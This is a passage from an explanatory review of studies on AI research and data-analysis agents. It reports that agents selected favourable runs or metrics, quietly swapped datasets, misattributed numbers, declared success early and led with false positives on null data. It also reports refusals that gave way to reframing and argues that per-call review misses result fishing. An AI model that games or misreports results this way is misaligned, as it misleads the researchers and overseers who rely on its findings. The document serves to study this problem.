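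Agent Laboratory instead tended to choose the benchmarks listed first. It took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it chose benchmarks. An agent choosing at random would do that about once in 4,845 runs. Removing the previous scores made little difference (79.6% of 927 runs). The list was in random order, so this habit did not favour easy datasets, but lists outside an experiment are rarely random. If a user or a search engine puts the most popular datasets first, an agent with this habit will use those, whether or not they suit the question.

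### Scores that should have been impossible

To find out whether the agents trained on test data, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels without telling the agents. They did this either in the validation and test sets only or in the training set as well. A program that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would then match only 80% or 70% of the test labels. A score well above that would mean that the program had seen the test labels, or that something else had gone wrong.

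Each system did 20 runs, and Luo and colleagues found no case in which either had trained on the test data. In four runs, however, AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100%, although the ceiling was 80% in two of them and 70% in the other two. The code showed that in these runs, and in a fifth that scored 80.3%, the agent had taken a subsample or generated new data instead of using the full dataset. A subsample would contain about the same share of flipped labels as the full set, so the near-perfect scores probably came from generated data with no flipped labels. The finished papers did not always mention the change.

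Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs. It used a subset of the data in one and made up a synthetic dataset in the other, and neither paper disclosed this. According to its logs, it did so to speed up training or prototyping. The run with synthetic data scored only 66%, so the substitution did not produce an impressive result.

Luo and colleagues suspect that the systems' internal feedback rewards quick solutions that score well, and their selection test makes this plausible. An agent may swap datasets only to save time, but if the scoring component selects for high test scores, it will tend to keep a run that scored 100% on easy data and drop one that scored 78% without the swap. The system then reports the shortcut's result as its finding, even though no step was meant to mislead.

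The finding of no peeking is limited, because the ceiling can only expose peeking in programs that were already doing well. Seven of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs had test accuracies below 54%, barely better than guessing. Such programs could gain several points from leaked labels and still stay far below the ceiling. However, Agent Laboratory did report those near-useless accuracies, so it was not publishing only impressive results.

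### Two metrics that disagree

The remaining test gave the agents a chance to pick a flattering metric. Luo and colleagues defined two versions of accuracy in which complicated rows count for more. In shape-weighted accuracy, each row's weight is the number of different shapes in it:

shape-weighted accuracy = (total weight of correctly classified rows) / (total weight of all rows)

Colour-weighted accuracy is calculated the same way, but with colours. Neither metric is a better measure of success. The researchers then flipped 30% of the test labels on rows that contained all four shapes, which lowers the shape-weighted score more, or on rows that contained all four colours, which lowers the colour-weighted score more. A simple reference program scored 68.0% on shape-weighted accuracy and 71.5% on colour-weighted accuracy with the first kind of noise, and 66.6% and 61.6% with the second.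 An opportunistic agent would report only the higher score, which is colour-weighted accuracy in the first case and shape-weighted accuracy in the second.

Which metrics Agent Laboratory reported depended mostly on the order in which the prompt named them. When the prompt named the shape metric first, the agent used that metric alone in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the lower score. According to the logs, it had chosen the metric while drafting its plan, before it had any results. When the prompt named the colour metric first, it reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape metric, which the noise had made the higher score each time. These three runs are the only hint of opportunism in the data, and with ten runs per setting they could easily be due to chance.

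AI Scientist-v2 reported both metrics in 22 of its 40 runs and only the shape metric in two. In the other 16 it replaced both with measures such as F1 (another common accuracy score), the training loss or one it had devised itself. Luo and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of deliberate misuse, which seems fair. But they did not report whether the substitutes looked better than the original metrics, so these 16 runs don't show whether the agent chose substitutes to improve its reported results.

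Agent Laboratory's choice of a study's main metric depends, strangely, on the order of two items in the prompt, so a user could steer it towards a favourable metric without intending to.

### Near-identical runs in InnovationEval

More recent evidence comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI of whether agents can invent new machine-learning techniques. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reported that the early answer was no. Owen and Bye (2026), in a summary also called *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, explain that the agents had to match the gains from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that the models had never seen. In this technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best efforts of recent frontier models achieved 15% of its gains, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time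 on experiments.

Owen and Bye's summary is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". According to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), the claims came from agents that launched many almost identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. When Owen removed the selection that fell outside the task's rules, little of the claimed improvement remained.

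Choosing the best run separately for each dataset inflates the results more than choosing one run overall. Suppose an agent makes ten equally good runs and tests each on four datasets, with independent random error in every score. On each dataset, the best of the ten scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. If the agent reports the best score for each dataset, its average over the four is also too high by 1.54. If it instead picks the one run with the best average, the errors partly cancel and the excess is only 0.77. The separately chosen scores also don't describe a model anybody could use, because no single run achieved all four.

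This is result fishing, and because little of it was disclosed, it is also selective reporting. It is closer to ordinary use than Luo and colleagues' selection test because the agents produced and chose these runs themselves.

The cause is probably different as well. In AI Scientist-v2, a fixed part of the harness compared candidates and returned a winner. The agents in InnovationEval chose to repeat nearly the same run, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that the transcripts showed the agents were aware of the practice. That makes the model's own behaviour a more likely cause, though having a published result to match may have encouraged it. An experimenter could separate the two by giving the same agents the same problem without a target.

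### Real numbers in the wrong place

Agents that select results so readily might also invent numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked into this with a public benchmark, Into the Unknown, in which nine agents each wrote follow-up papers to fifteen recent articles in the computational and physical sciences. A judge built on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, checked each of the 135 papers four times. Only 21 passed its research integrity checks.

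When Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined the individual criteria, they found that the most common fault was a mismatch between the paper and the code, which occurred in 52% of the relevant checks. In 38%, the judge could not properly trace the reported numbers. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs recorded 320. Another reported ten repeats, but the agent had run nine. Selective reporting turned up in 5% of checks, and hard-coded values (results typed directly into the code) in only 1%.

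The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results.

| Where the number came from | Count |
|---|---|
| The result that the paper described | 158 |
| A different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Nowhere in the agent's files | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the files but misattributed. The sample over-represented numbers that an automated checker had already traced, and after correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues put the misattributed share of unsupported numbers at 81%. The other six had no source in the files. Some came from earlier literature, and the agent seems to have calculated others while writing and never saved them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that nobody could establish from the files alone that any of the six was invented.

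Some of the misattributed numbers were strange. One agent reported a standard deviation as an error rate. Another gave 1.57 as a multiplier for the cost of a quantum circuit, but the only matching number in its files was the 1.57 seconds that one step had taken. These mistakes look like poor record-keeping.

Other errors would be more worrying if they were systematic. In one paper, the agent credited its proposed method with the baseline's score. In another, it reported a single run's value as an average over three runs. If agents do this mostly with their best runs, misattribution is another way to report selectively. If the errors are random, about as many should hurt the agent's case as help it. The labels can't be used to tell which is happening, because they record where each number came from but not whether it made the result look better.

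The 5% figure for selective reporting is also hard to reconcile with InnovationEval. The tasks may explain some of the difference, since a follow-up paper in physics does not have to match a published score. But the figure also depends on an automated judge detecting what a paper has left out. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, built on Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the submissions, it passed 12 on integrity, while the first judge passed six. Because the verdicts depend so much on the judge, 5% should not be taken as a reliable rate.

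The human labels have weaknesses too. Both annotators belonged to the research team, although they could not see the automated checker's verdicts. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labelled, after the first annotator had revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the same annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers, only 75% of the labels stayed the same, and every change was towards "wrong source". The true number of misattributions may therefore be somewhat higher.

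All nine agents had the same tasks, yet the rate of mismatches between paper and code ranged from 0% for GPT-6 Astra to between 56% and 84% for the six weakest agents. The tasks alone can't explain differences that large. Longer runs also had lower integrity scores, but the link disappeared once Alfaqeeh and colleagues controlled for which agent had done the run. The remaining explanations are the model and the harness around it, but the researchers can't separate their effects because the agents did not all run in the same harness.

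### Declaring success too early

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a failure that can occur without selection between runs. Trehan and Chopra built a pipeline of six agents on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and used it to pursue four research ideas. Anthropic's Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the papers. Three of the ideas failed during the experiments or when the results came in. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

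Throughout, the agents claimed successes that had not happened. One called its hypothesis "successfully validated" because its method matched the baseline, but its error of zero came only from a dummy reward signal. In another case, the agents kept testing a hypothesis even though their baseline performed 95% below its established level, which made any comparison meaningless. In the writing stage, Claude Code called limited results the first of their kind. Even in the successful project, no agent flagged a set of degenerate outputs until a person stepped in.

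Trehan and Chopra suspect that models learn to interpret everything positively during reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. This could happen if raters reward agreeable and encouraging answers. The guess is reasonable, but they did not compare models with and without such training.

Trehan and Chopra also found a cause in their own pipeline. The agent that evaluated the experiments relied on reports from the agent that ran them and did not examine the raw logs, so it treated over-optimistic summaries as evidence. They recommend making the evaluator read the original outputs, which requires no retraining.

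Declaring success too early can bias the results even if every experiment runs only once. In this pipeline, an apparent failure could send the idea or hypothesis back for revision, while an apparent success went on towards the paper. Mistakes that make a method look bad are then more likely to be rechecked than mistakes that make it look good. Human researchers have the same weakness. Trehan and Chopra's evidence is qualitative and comes from four ideas with one implementation each, so it gives no estimate of how often agents declare success too early.

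Some later agents have written less boastfully, but apparently without more restraint in their analysis. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reported on a 2026 study in which agents, mainly built on Claude Opus 4.8, spent up to six days on research questions from unpublished conference submissions. The people who had written those submissions reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. One reviewer, David Africa, complained that the writing was "heavily hedged", often so much that it hid what the agents had done, but he also thought the results were "clearly a result of post hoc choices". The agents had also consulted several automated review tools, given too much weight to the most lenient one, and cited it in their final reports.

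## What do data-analysis agents report when there is nothing to find?

Any significant result that an agent reports on null data is a false positive, so the correct answer is known in advance. In 2026, Gunsilius and colleagues used null data to test agents that analyse data as a social scientist would.

### A job programme that did nothing

They simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment-support programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants at four sites, and half of those at each site were randomly assigned to the programme. The data recorded nine outcomes, including employment, earnings, debt and psychological distress, at 6 and 12 months. The formulas that generated these outcomes did not include the programme, so its true effect on each was zero.

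Each agent received one dataset, a codebook and a request for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. It was invited to compare outcomes, dates and groups of participants, and told to explain its choice, discuss the exploratory nature of the finding and describe the alternatives it had considered. The agent had to use the general method set out in the codebook, a regression of an outcome on programme membership, but could choose the outcome, date, participants and control variables.

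All four agents in the experiment reported false positives far more often than the 5% expected from a single test chosen in advance. The table also shows whether their reports of significant results opened with a concrete reason to doubt the finding. A language model judged this from the first 800 characters of each report, with the statistics hidden. Merely calling the finding exploratory did not count.

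| Agent | Led with p ≤ 0.05 | Opening gave no reason for doubt | Opening gave a warning | Opening said the finding fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 70% | 11% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 31% | 4% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 35% | 12% | 54% |

(The last three columns are percentages of the significant reports. A few runs ended in errors or refusals, which is why two of the totals fall short of 100.)

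Luna's false positives came from picking tests after seeing the results, not from bad code. In a companion experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues took the programs Luna had written for its chosen analyses and ran them on fresh datasets with no effect. The results were significant between 4.1% and 5.9% of the time, as expected for valid tests.

Nine outcomes at two dates give 18 obvious tests. If these were independent, at least one would be significant in 60% of datasets. The true figure is probably lower because the outcomes are correlated, so Luna must have searched more widely to reach 98%, perhaps by trying subgroups or different control variables. Among reports that led with a significant result, the median number of tests the agent reported running was 90 for Luna and over 300 for each of the others. Opus had the highest median, 378, but led with a significant result least often. If it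 searched as widely in its other runs, it must often have found a significant result but led with something else.

In the companion experiment, the programme raised employment after 12 months by 6.2 percentage points, with knock-on effects on hours, earnings and training. Luna reported a significant result on all 99 usable datasets, compared with 98% when the programme did nothing, so knowing only that Luna found a significant effect tells a reader almost nothing about whether the programme works. By contrast, a test of employment at 12 months, fixed in advance, was significant in 79% of the datasets with the effect and would be significant in about 5% without it. Still, in 87 of the 99 datasets, Luna led with an outcome that the programme had changed.

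### Placebo treatments in real studies

Agents might search simulated data for results in ways they would not search real data. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore repeated the test with data from three published economics studies: a study of a workplace wellness programme, a study of a video on long-term finances for mothers who worked in schools, and a study of how consumers make ethical purchases. In the first two, they shuffled the record of who had received the treatment, which breaks any link between treatment and outcomes but leaves the rest of the data unchanged. The third study had no suitable treatment, so they invented one and assigned it to respondents at random.

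The researchers also renamed the variables, changed the years and removed anything that identified the studies, in case the agent had memorized the published results. A search of the logs from 24,542 sessions found no mention of the studies' authors or titles.

Luna, the only agent in this part of the work, reported a significant finding on all 34 wellness datasets, 33 of the 34 datasets on mothers and 32 of the 34 on consumers, or 97.1% overall. The tidiness of simulated data therefore does not explain the first result. But all three studies used almost the same request as the simulation, so they can't show how much the request's wording mattered.

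### How much of this comes from the request?

Gunsilius and colleagues describe the request as relatively mild pressure. Nobody asked for a significant result, and the instruction to discuss alternatives countered the pressure. But "compelling" is a loaded word, and nothing in the request indicated that the team would accept a report of no effect. A new research assistant given the same brief might well also report the most striking difference in the data.

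The experiment did not test other wordings of the request, so it cannot show how much of the result came from the wording and how much from the agents. An experimenter could measure the effect of the wording by giving the agents the same 100 datasets with a plain question, such as whether the programme had raised employment after a year, or with the original request and a note that finding nothing is an acceptable answer. The wording doesn't explain the differences between agents, though, because all four received the same request and their rates ranged from 54% to 98%.

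Not all of the false findings are selective reporting in the sense used here, either. The agents were told to describe their alternatives, and many reports included a correction for multiple tests, though none applied it to the headline p-value. A reader of the whole report may therefore have enough information to discount its main finding.

Someone who reads only the opening of a report often sees no concrete reason to doubt the finding. Multiplying the first two columns of the table gives the share of all null datasets on which an agent led with a significant finding and gave no such reason in the opening. That share is about 83% for Luna, 62% for Sol, 23% for Sonnet and 19% for Opus. The Claude models did much better on this measure than their raw rates suggest. Sol, one of the four models compared, judged the openings, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

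Sonnet was more restrained when the request was blunter. Gunsilius and colleagues gave several agents the data from a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, which compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked each agent for the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses it could justify, and ran each one about 3,000 times on random subsets of the restaurants to see whether its choice of analysis depended on the result.

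Sol's choice of analysis depended on significance. It chose its original analysis in 18.1% of the subsets where that analysis looked at least as significant as it had on the full data, and in 8.9% of the others. Sonnet's figures were 90.2% and 90.4%, so its choice did not noticeably depend on significance. Sonnet declined to lead with the strongest result in 97% of these runs. On the full data, it wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence", so by its own account it had looked at about 30 results.

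Sonnet declined just as often when the researchers disguised the data, which suggests that its caution did not come from recognising Card and Krueger's famous study. It named Card and Krueger in 19% of sessions with the original data and 11% with the disguised data.

Sonnet thus refused to select by significance when openly asked to, yet led with a significant false finding on 74% of the null datasets when asked only for something compelling. The vaguer request may be more dangerous because it doesn't name the practice that the model would refuse. However, the tasks also differed in that the minimum-wage request specified the general design and asked about employment, which left much less to choose than a trial with nine outcomes.

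### One paragraph of belief

A user can also influence an agent without asking for a particular result. In the experiment that produced the hundred immigration models, Miao and colleagues gave each agent a short paragraph stating a prior belief, paraphrased from a real position in the literature. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and use its best statistical judgement, and did not tell any agent to favour a result.

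The researchers used four questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For the first two, they gave agents opposite beliefs about the direction of the effect. For the other two, some agents believed in an effect and others were sceptical. There were 160 agents, twenty for each belief on each question, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent chose what to report from a hundred models fitted over ten rounds. The results below cover only the 137 reports that passed an independent review for major errors.

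On all four questions, the agents' findings leaned towards the beliefs they started with. On the immigration question, the agents can be compared with people, because 42 human research teams with a known stance on immigration had analysed the same survey. The estimates from the pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams differed on average by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. The gap between the two groups of agents was 0.020, which Miao and colleagues give as 72% of the human gap.

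The human gap also varies across analyses. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that earlier work on the same immigration project, and on a similar one about football referees, found only a weak link between analysts' beliefs about a hypothesis and what they reported. The 72% comparison is with a later analysis that grouped the teams by their views on immigration policy.

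The agents differed from each other much more in statistical significance. Miao and colleagues report an average difference of 5.7 in the z-statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error), compared with 0.6 between the human groups. Gunsilius and colleagues got 4.2 by reading the values off one of the paper's supplementary figures. Even 4.2 is seven times the human difference, so the agents' opposing reports would have looked far more conclusive than the human teams' reports.

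The gap also appeared when Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures so that they had no relation to welfare attitudes. The two groups of agents still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.008, about two-fifths of the gap on the real data. The agents' choices alone can therefore create a disagreement. The gap may be larger on real data because immigration is correlated with many other differences between countries, and analysts can reasonably disagree about which of those to control for.

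The researchers had a log of every model, so they could see when the opposing agents' results diverged. In the first round, the results were nearly identical on all four questions. The gap grew as each agent used earlier results to decide what to try next. It grew again at the end, when agents chose a final model that fit their belief better than the average model from their last round did. Both steps added substantially to the gap on every question.

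For example, two agents fitted simple regressions, and both found that more immigration went with slightly less support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration belief recorded this as a consistent negative effect. The other wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and switched to models that compare each country only with itself over time. A competent analyst might give either response. This is Gelman and Loken's "forking paths" problem, in which the choice of analysis depends on the data, except that here it also depends on which result the analyst prefers.

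Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, and again when they fixed in advance the exact quantity every agent had to estimate, so the gap did not depend on one harness or on a loosely worded question.

Each run took roughly 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, or less than two cents per fitted model. At that price, all 160 runs cost around $270, whereas Bertran and colleagues note that coordinating a project with many human teams takes months or years. The low cost also makes it possible to fish for results without any agent misbehaving. A person who wants a certain conclusion could buy twenty complete analyses for about $34 and publish the most convenient one.

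### Requests that agents refuse, and how they give way

Agents showed more restraint in other experiments. Miao and colleagues summarise the results of a Stanford technical report, *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher and colleagues, 2026), together with those of Bertran and colleagues. They report that explicit prompting could push agents into inflating their estimates, but that ordinary requests, or requests that merely hinted at a direction, shifted the results only modestly.

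The agents that Asher and colleagues tested sometimes refused to p-hack, but the refusals did not always hold. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), a paper on agents that help companies compare versions of a product, describes a user who asked for valid reasons to exclude a day of data. It cites Asher and colleagues to show that this kind of reframing gets past the refusals. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) links the general risk to sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its output to what the user seems to want.

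When an agent's refusal depends on how a request is worded, it protects against users who ask for p-hacking more or less by name. It does little for users who sincerely wonder whether they can drop an awkward data point. These users are probably far more common, and they may not know that they are asking for anything improper.

Bertran and colleagues measured the effect of the instruction most directly. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models from 2025 on three real datasets, about football referees, programmers using AI tools, and television news and political views. Each agent had to say whether its analysis supported a given hypothesis. The researchers used five versions of the instruction. They kept one neutral, described the hypothesis as implausible in another, and described it as plausible in a third. In the fourth, they asked the agent to look for supporting analyses within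 conventional practice, and in the fifth they openly encouraged it to search for a favourable result.

Changing the instruction from "implausible" to "plausible" made only a modest difference. Changing it from "implausible" to open encouragement raised the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The data were the same under every instruction, so a shift that large had to come from the analysis. The shift is not a false positive rate, because nobody knows the true answer for these datasets.

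A second language model audited every run and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented output or an analysis that answered the wrong question. The rejection rate depended on both the model and the instruction. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 5% with the neutral instruction and 48% with open encouragement. It rose from 29% to 84% for Qwen3 Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, but only from 29% to 32% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between instructions but did not close it.

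These results seem to conflict with Miao and colleagues' finding that belief alone produced large gaps. The amount of searching may explain the difference. Miao and colleagues required every agent to fit a hundred models, and the opposing agents had hardly diverged after the first ten. Bertran and colleagues let their agents stop whenever they had an answer. If the agents usually stopped early, a belief had little chance to influence what they tried. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two experiments also used different models and data.

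Pressure to match a known answer can bias an agent's choice of analysis, and it can also lead the agent to fabricate results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on reproducing published results, with and without an instruction that encouraged them to search for analyses close to the original. When an analysis could not be completed, both agents correctly said so without the instruction. With it, they reported plausible but wrong output based on numbers from the published paper. The instruction also raised Claude Code's accuracy from 93.4% to 94.1% and Codex's from 62.1% to 74.1%, but this is no evidence of good practice, because a search aimed at a published number should make a match more likely.

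### The same beliefs with newer models

By November 2026, the belief experiment no longer worked on the latest models. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration part with the original prompts. They first rebuilt the data, because the file Miao and colleagues had distributed assigned some respondents to the wrong country. The original model gave similar results on both files, so the error made little difference.

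The earlier result was replicated with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the 18 anti-immigration agents whose work passed review, 13 reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of the 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its belief. The average z-statistics of the two sides differed by 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, but by only 0.4 with Sonnet 5.5 and 0.2 with GPT-6-Luna, and these smaller differences were in the opposite direction to the beliefs. Sonnet 5.5 ran in the same harness as Sonnet 4.6, so the change of model probably caused the difference.

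At least one of the newer models, Luna, still selects results. It ignored the beliefs, but it also reported a significant finding on 97 of 99 null datasets. Gunsilius and colleagues, writing as someone who worked with pro-immigration groups, then asked it for the most compelling finding on immigration and welfare. Luna tried six outcomes, found a negative estimate for each, and led with the one that had "the clearest negative estimate", although this was the opposite of what its client would have liked. In its log, Luna described the extra regressions as "a breadth check, not a result-driven decision". But when the researchers re-ran it on subsets of countries, it chose this analysis in 79 of 500 cases where the result looked at least as significant as the original and in only 32 of 500 where it did not.

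Luna led with this same negative finding in 13 of 20 runs with the pro-immigration request and in 11 of 20 with an anti-immigration version. The client's politics made no clear difference to which finding it led with, but the strength of the result did. A test only for bias towards the user's opinion would not have detected a problem with Luna.

Gunsilius and colleagues connect the failed repetition to a 2026 paper by Queen and Zou, which they cite for the claim that most findings about language models disappear or weaken within 15 months of publication. (Zou also worked on the belief experiment.) The same caution applies to the rates of 54% to 98% on null data and to the refusals that Asher and colleagues saw in early 2026, because these results describe particular models in particular harnesses, and later versions could do better or worse.

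### How much the design leaves open

None of these experiments varied the model, the instruction and the freedom of design together, so the three factors can't be ranked. Freedom of design is the easiest for a researcher to control, and the minimum-wage data give some idea of which choices matter most. How Luna measured employment and whether it allowed for differences between restaurant chains accounted for most of the variation in significance between its analyses. Luna chose each of the main options at least twice as often when that option gave the most significant result as when it did not, and one of them 12.6 times as often.

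Luna did not choose its measure of employment by significance alone. In 39% of the cases where another measure would have given a more significant result, it used full-time-equivalent staff excluding managers. It evidently treated this measure as a sensible default and sometimes abandoned it for a better p-value. A researcher could have removed most of the opportunity to do so by specifying the measure and the treatment of chains.

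Specifying only the quantity to estimate still leaves agents room to reach different results. Bertran and colleagues did this for all three of their datasets, and the estimates on television news ranged from negative to positive because the agents chose different control variables, regression methods and ways of combining survey years. In a separate check, the researchers gave agents one human team's documented analysis from the football-referee project and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, and the choices the team had not documented did not change the conclusion. This check covered one analysis of one dataset, and an agent under pressure for a compelling finding might depart from the plan more freely.

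## Why does checking each tool call miss the problem?

A harness can pause before each tool call for a person or a second program to approve it, and it can test the output afterwards. These checks catch many faults in an agent's work, but they don't catch result fishing. An invented example shows why.

### Forty calls that all pass

Suppose a health service has tested text-message reminders on 1,200 patients with high blood pressure by sending them to a randomly chosen half. The reminders had no effect. The service gives an agent the data and asks what the reminders achieved.

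The data cover five outcomes: blood pressure, missed appointments, prescriptions collected, weight and self-rated health. The agent tests each outcome among all patients, patients under 60 and patients aged 60 or over, with and without control variables. That makes 30 regressions, and the agent fits each one in a separate call. For every call, a reviewer checks whether the command was permitted, whether the code ran, whether the output matches the code and whether the method is appropriate.

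| Calls | What the agent does | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Lists the files and reads the codebook | Permitted commands, no errors |
| 3–5 | Loads the data, prints averages, counts missing values | The code runs and the counts are right |
| 6–35 | Fits 30 regressions | Each is a standard method for a randomised trial, and each estimate matches its code |
| 36 | Plots missed appointments among patients under 60 | The plot matches the data |
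| 37–38 | Saves and runs a script that fits one regression | The agent may write to this folder, and the method is sound |
| 39 | Writes the report, copying the estimate and p-value from the script's output | The numbers match |
| 40 | Reopens the report to check the layout | Permitted command, no errors |

In the report, the agent writes that reminders reduced missed appointments among patients under 60, with a p-value of 0.012. It describes the regression accurately and suggests that younger patients are more used to acting on text messages, but it does not mention the other 29 regressions.

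Every call passes, but the report is still misleading. If the reminders have no effect, the two age groups are equal in size and the control variables barely change the results, each outcome has about an 11.5% chance of a significant result in at least one of the three groups. If the five outcomes are also independent, the chance of at least one significant result across all of them is 1 − 0.885^5, or about 46%. An agent that always reports its smallest p-value would therefore report a false finding in nearly half of such trials.

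A stricter reviewer would not help, because the regression in the report has nothing wrong with it.

### One script, two p-values

Gunsilius and colleagues set out the underlying problem formally. Write D for the data, q for one particular analysis and p_q(D) for the p-value it gives. If the analyst fixes q before seeing the data and the null hypothesis is true, a valid test guarantees that

Pr(p_q(D) ≤ 0.05) ≤ 0.05

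Now let Q be the analysis an agent chooses after looking at D. Someone reading about q in the agent's report needs a different guarantee:

Pr(p_q(D) ≤ 0.05 | Q = q) ≤ 0.05

The vertical bar means "given that", so this is the false positive rate among the datasets on which the agent chooses q. The first guarantee does not imply the second.

Even a mild preference for small p-values can almost double the false positive rate of an exactly valid test. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two analyses and picks the first with probability 1 − p, where p is the first analysis's p-value. It picks the first analysis 95% of the time when p is 0.05, and still picks it 10% of the time when p is 0.90. If there is no effect, every value of p is equally likely, so the agent picks the first analysis half the time overall. The chance that p is at most u and the agent picks the first analysis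 is u − u²/2. Dividing by one half gives the chance that p is at most u when the agent has picked the first analysis, which is 2u − u². At a threshold of 0.05, the false positive rate for that analysis is therefore 9.75% instead of 5%.

Suppose a statistician at the health service wrote down, before the trial began, that she would test missed appointments among patients under 60, with the same controls that the agent later used. When the data arrive, she runs the same script as the agent and also gets 0.012. Her p-value is valid but the agent's is not, because of how each of them came to run the script. A call-level check can't detect this difference, however sophisticated it is, because it receives the same code and output in both cases and so must give the same result.

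### Sound programs and an unsound choice

Gunsilius and colleagues measured the two things separately, using the code that GPT-6-Luna wrote when the employment programme really worked. They tested two effect sizes, with 99 usable datasets for each, and reran Luna's code on new data.

| Data | Share of significant results |
|---|---|
| The datasets on which Luna chose its analyses | 100% |
| New datasets, programme raises employment by 9.6 points | 98.0% |
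| New datasets, programme raises employment by 6.2 points | 67.9% |
| New datasets, programme does nothing | 4.1% to 5.9% |

If the researchers used 4,000 datasets for the last row, as they did for the rows with an effect, a test with a true rate of exactly 5% would have a standard error of about 0.34 percentage points. Among 198 such tests, the highest and lowest rates would typically be about 0.9 points above and below 5%. The observed range is therefore what chance alone would give, and there is no sign that any of the programs was faulty.

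With the smaller effect, the rate fell from 100% to 67.9% once the programs had to work on data that had not guided the choice. It fell partly because Luna had sometimes led with an outcome that the programme did not affect.

Luna's 97 false positives on 99 null datasets came from a different set of programs. But Luna wrote both sets for the same request, and the codebook prescribed the same general method, so the programs from the null data were probably not much worse. If they were equally sound, each test had a false positive rate of about 5%, and Luna's choice of which tests to report raised the rate to 98%.

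The researchers also got direct evidence of how Luna chose its analyses on the null data by re-running it on random subsamples of those datasets. It returned to its original analysis in 10.1% of the subsamples where that analysis looked at least as significant as before, and in about 0.3% of the others.

### Reviewing whole analyses

Reviewers can miss the problem even when they see a complete analysis rather than a single call. In the belief experiment, Miao and colleagues wrote a summary of each reported analysis, covering its outcome, sample, controls, model and method of inference. Reviewers had to decide whether the analysis contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. A reviewer built on GPT-5.4 passed 137 of 160 analyses. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field then judged each of 40 analyses, without knowing that an AI had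 produced them, and a majority of the three passed 31.

Agents with opposing beliefs reached opposing conclusions but passed the AI review at similar rates. Trained human reviewers, who saw the analyses one at a time, found 31 of 40 acceptable, though this figure is rough because they often disagreed with one another.

An analyst can reasonably measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or the number arriving, but the choice can tilt the result. After adjusting for the other choices, Miao and colleagues found that using arrivals raised the odds of a positive estimate about fivefold, while using the number of residents cut them by almost nine-tenths. Agents with a pro-immigration belief had about twice the odds of using arrivals as agents with the opposite belief. A reviewer who approves each regression separately has no grounds to reject either measure, and would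 never see that one group of agents kept choosing the measure that suited its belief.

The minimum-wage experiment gave the same result with a newer model, Luna. GPT-6.1-Sol judged 98.5% of Luna's analyses to be methodologically sound, and the figure rose to 99.5% after Claude Opus 5.5 audited Sol's verdicts. Yet Gunsilius and colleagues estimated that Luna was 1.9 times as likely to choose its original analysis when that analysis was statistically significant as it was overall.

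### Leaving something out is not a call

In the invented trace, the report is misleading because the agent left out 29 regressions. The agent didn't need a tool call to omit them, so the reviewer had nothing to approve or refuse. If the agent had deleted a results file instead, the reviewer could have questioned the deletion.

The reviewer could require every report to state how many analyses the agent ran. The reviewer could then confirm from call 39 alone that the report contained a number, but not that the number was right. Checking the number requires going back to calls 6 to 35, so it can't be done by reviewing each call separately.

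The agent also decided to lead with missed appointments outside any tool call, while generating text somewhere between the last regression and the plot. Gunsilius and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they labelled the steps of more than 2,900 minimum-wage runs by purpose. They could identify steps in which an agent openly compared several results or adopted one as its main analysis. But they treat their count as a minimum, because they expect most of the comparing to happen in internal reasoning, which the GPT models return only as summaries.

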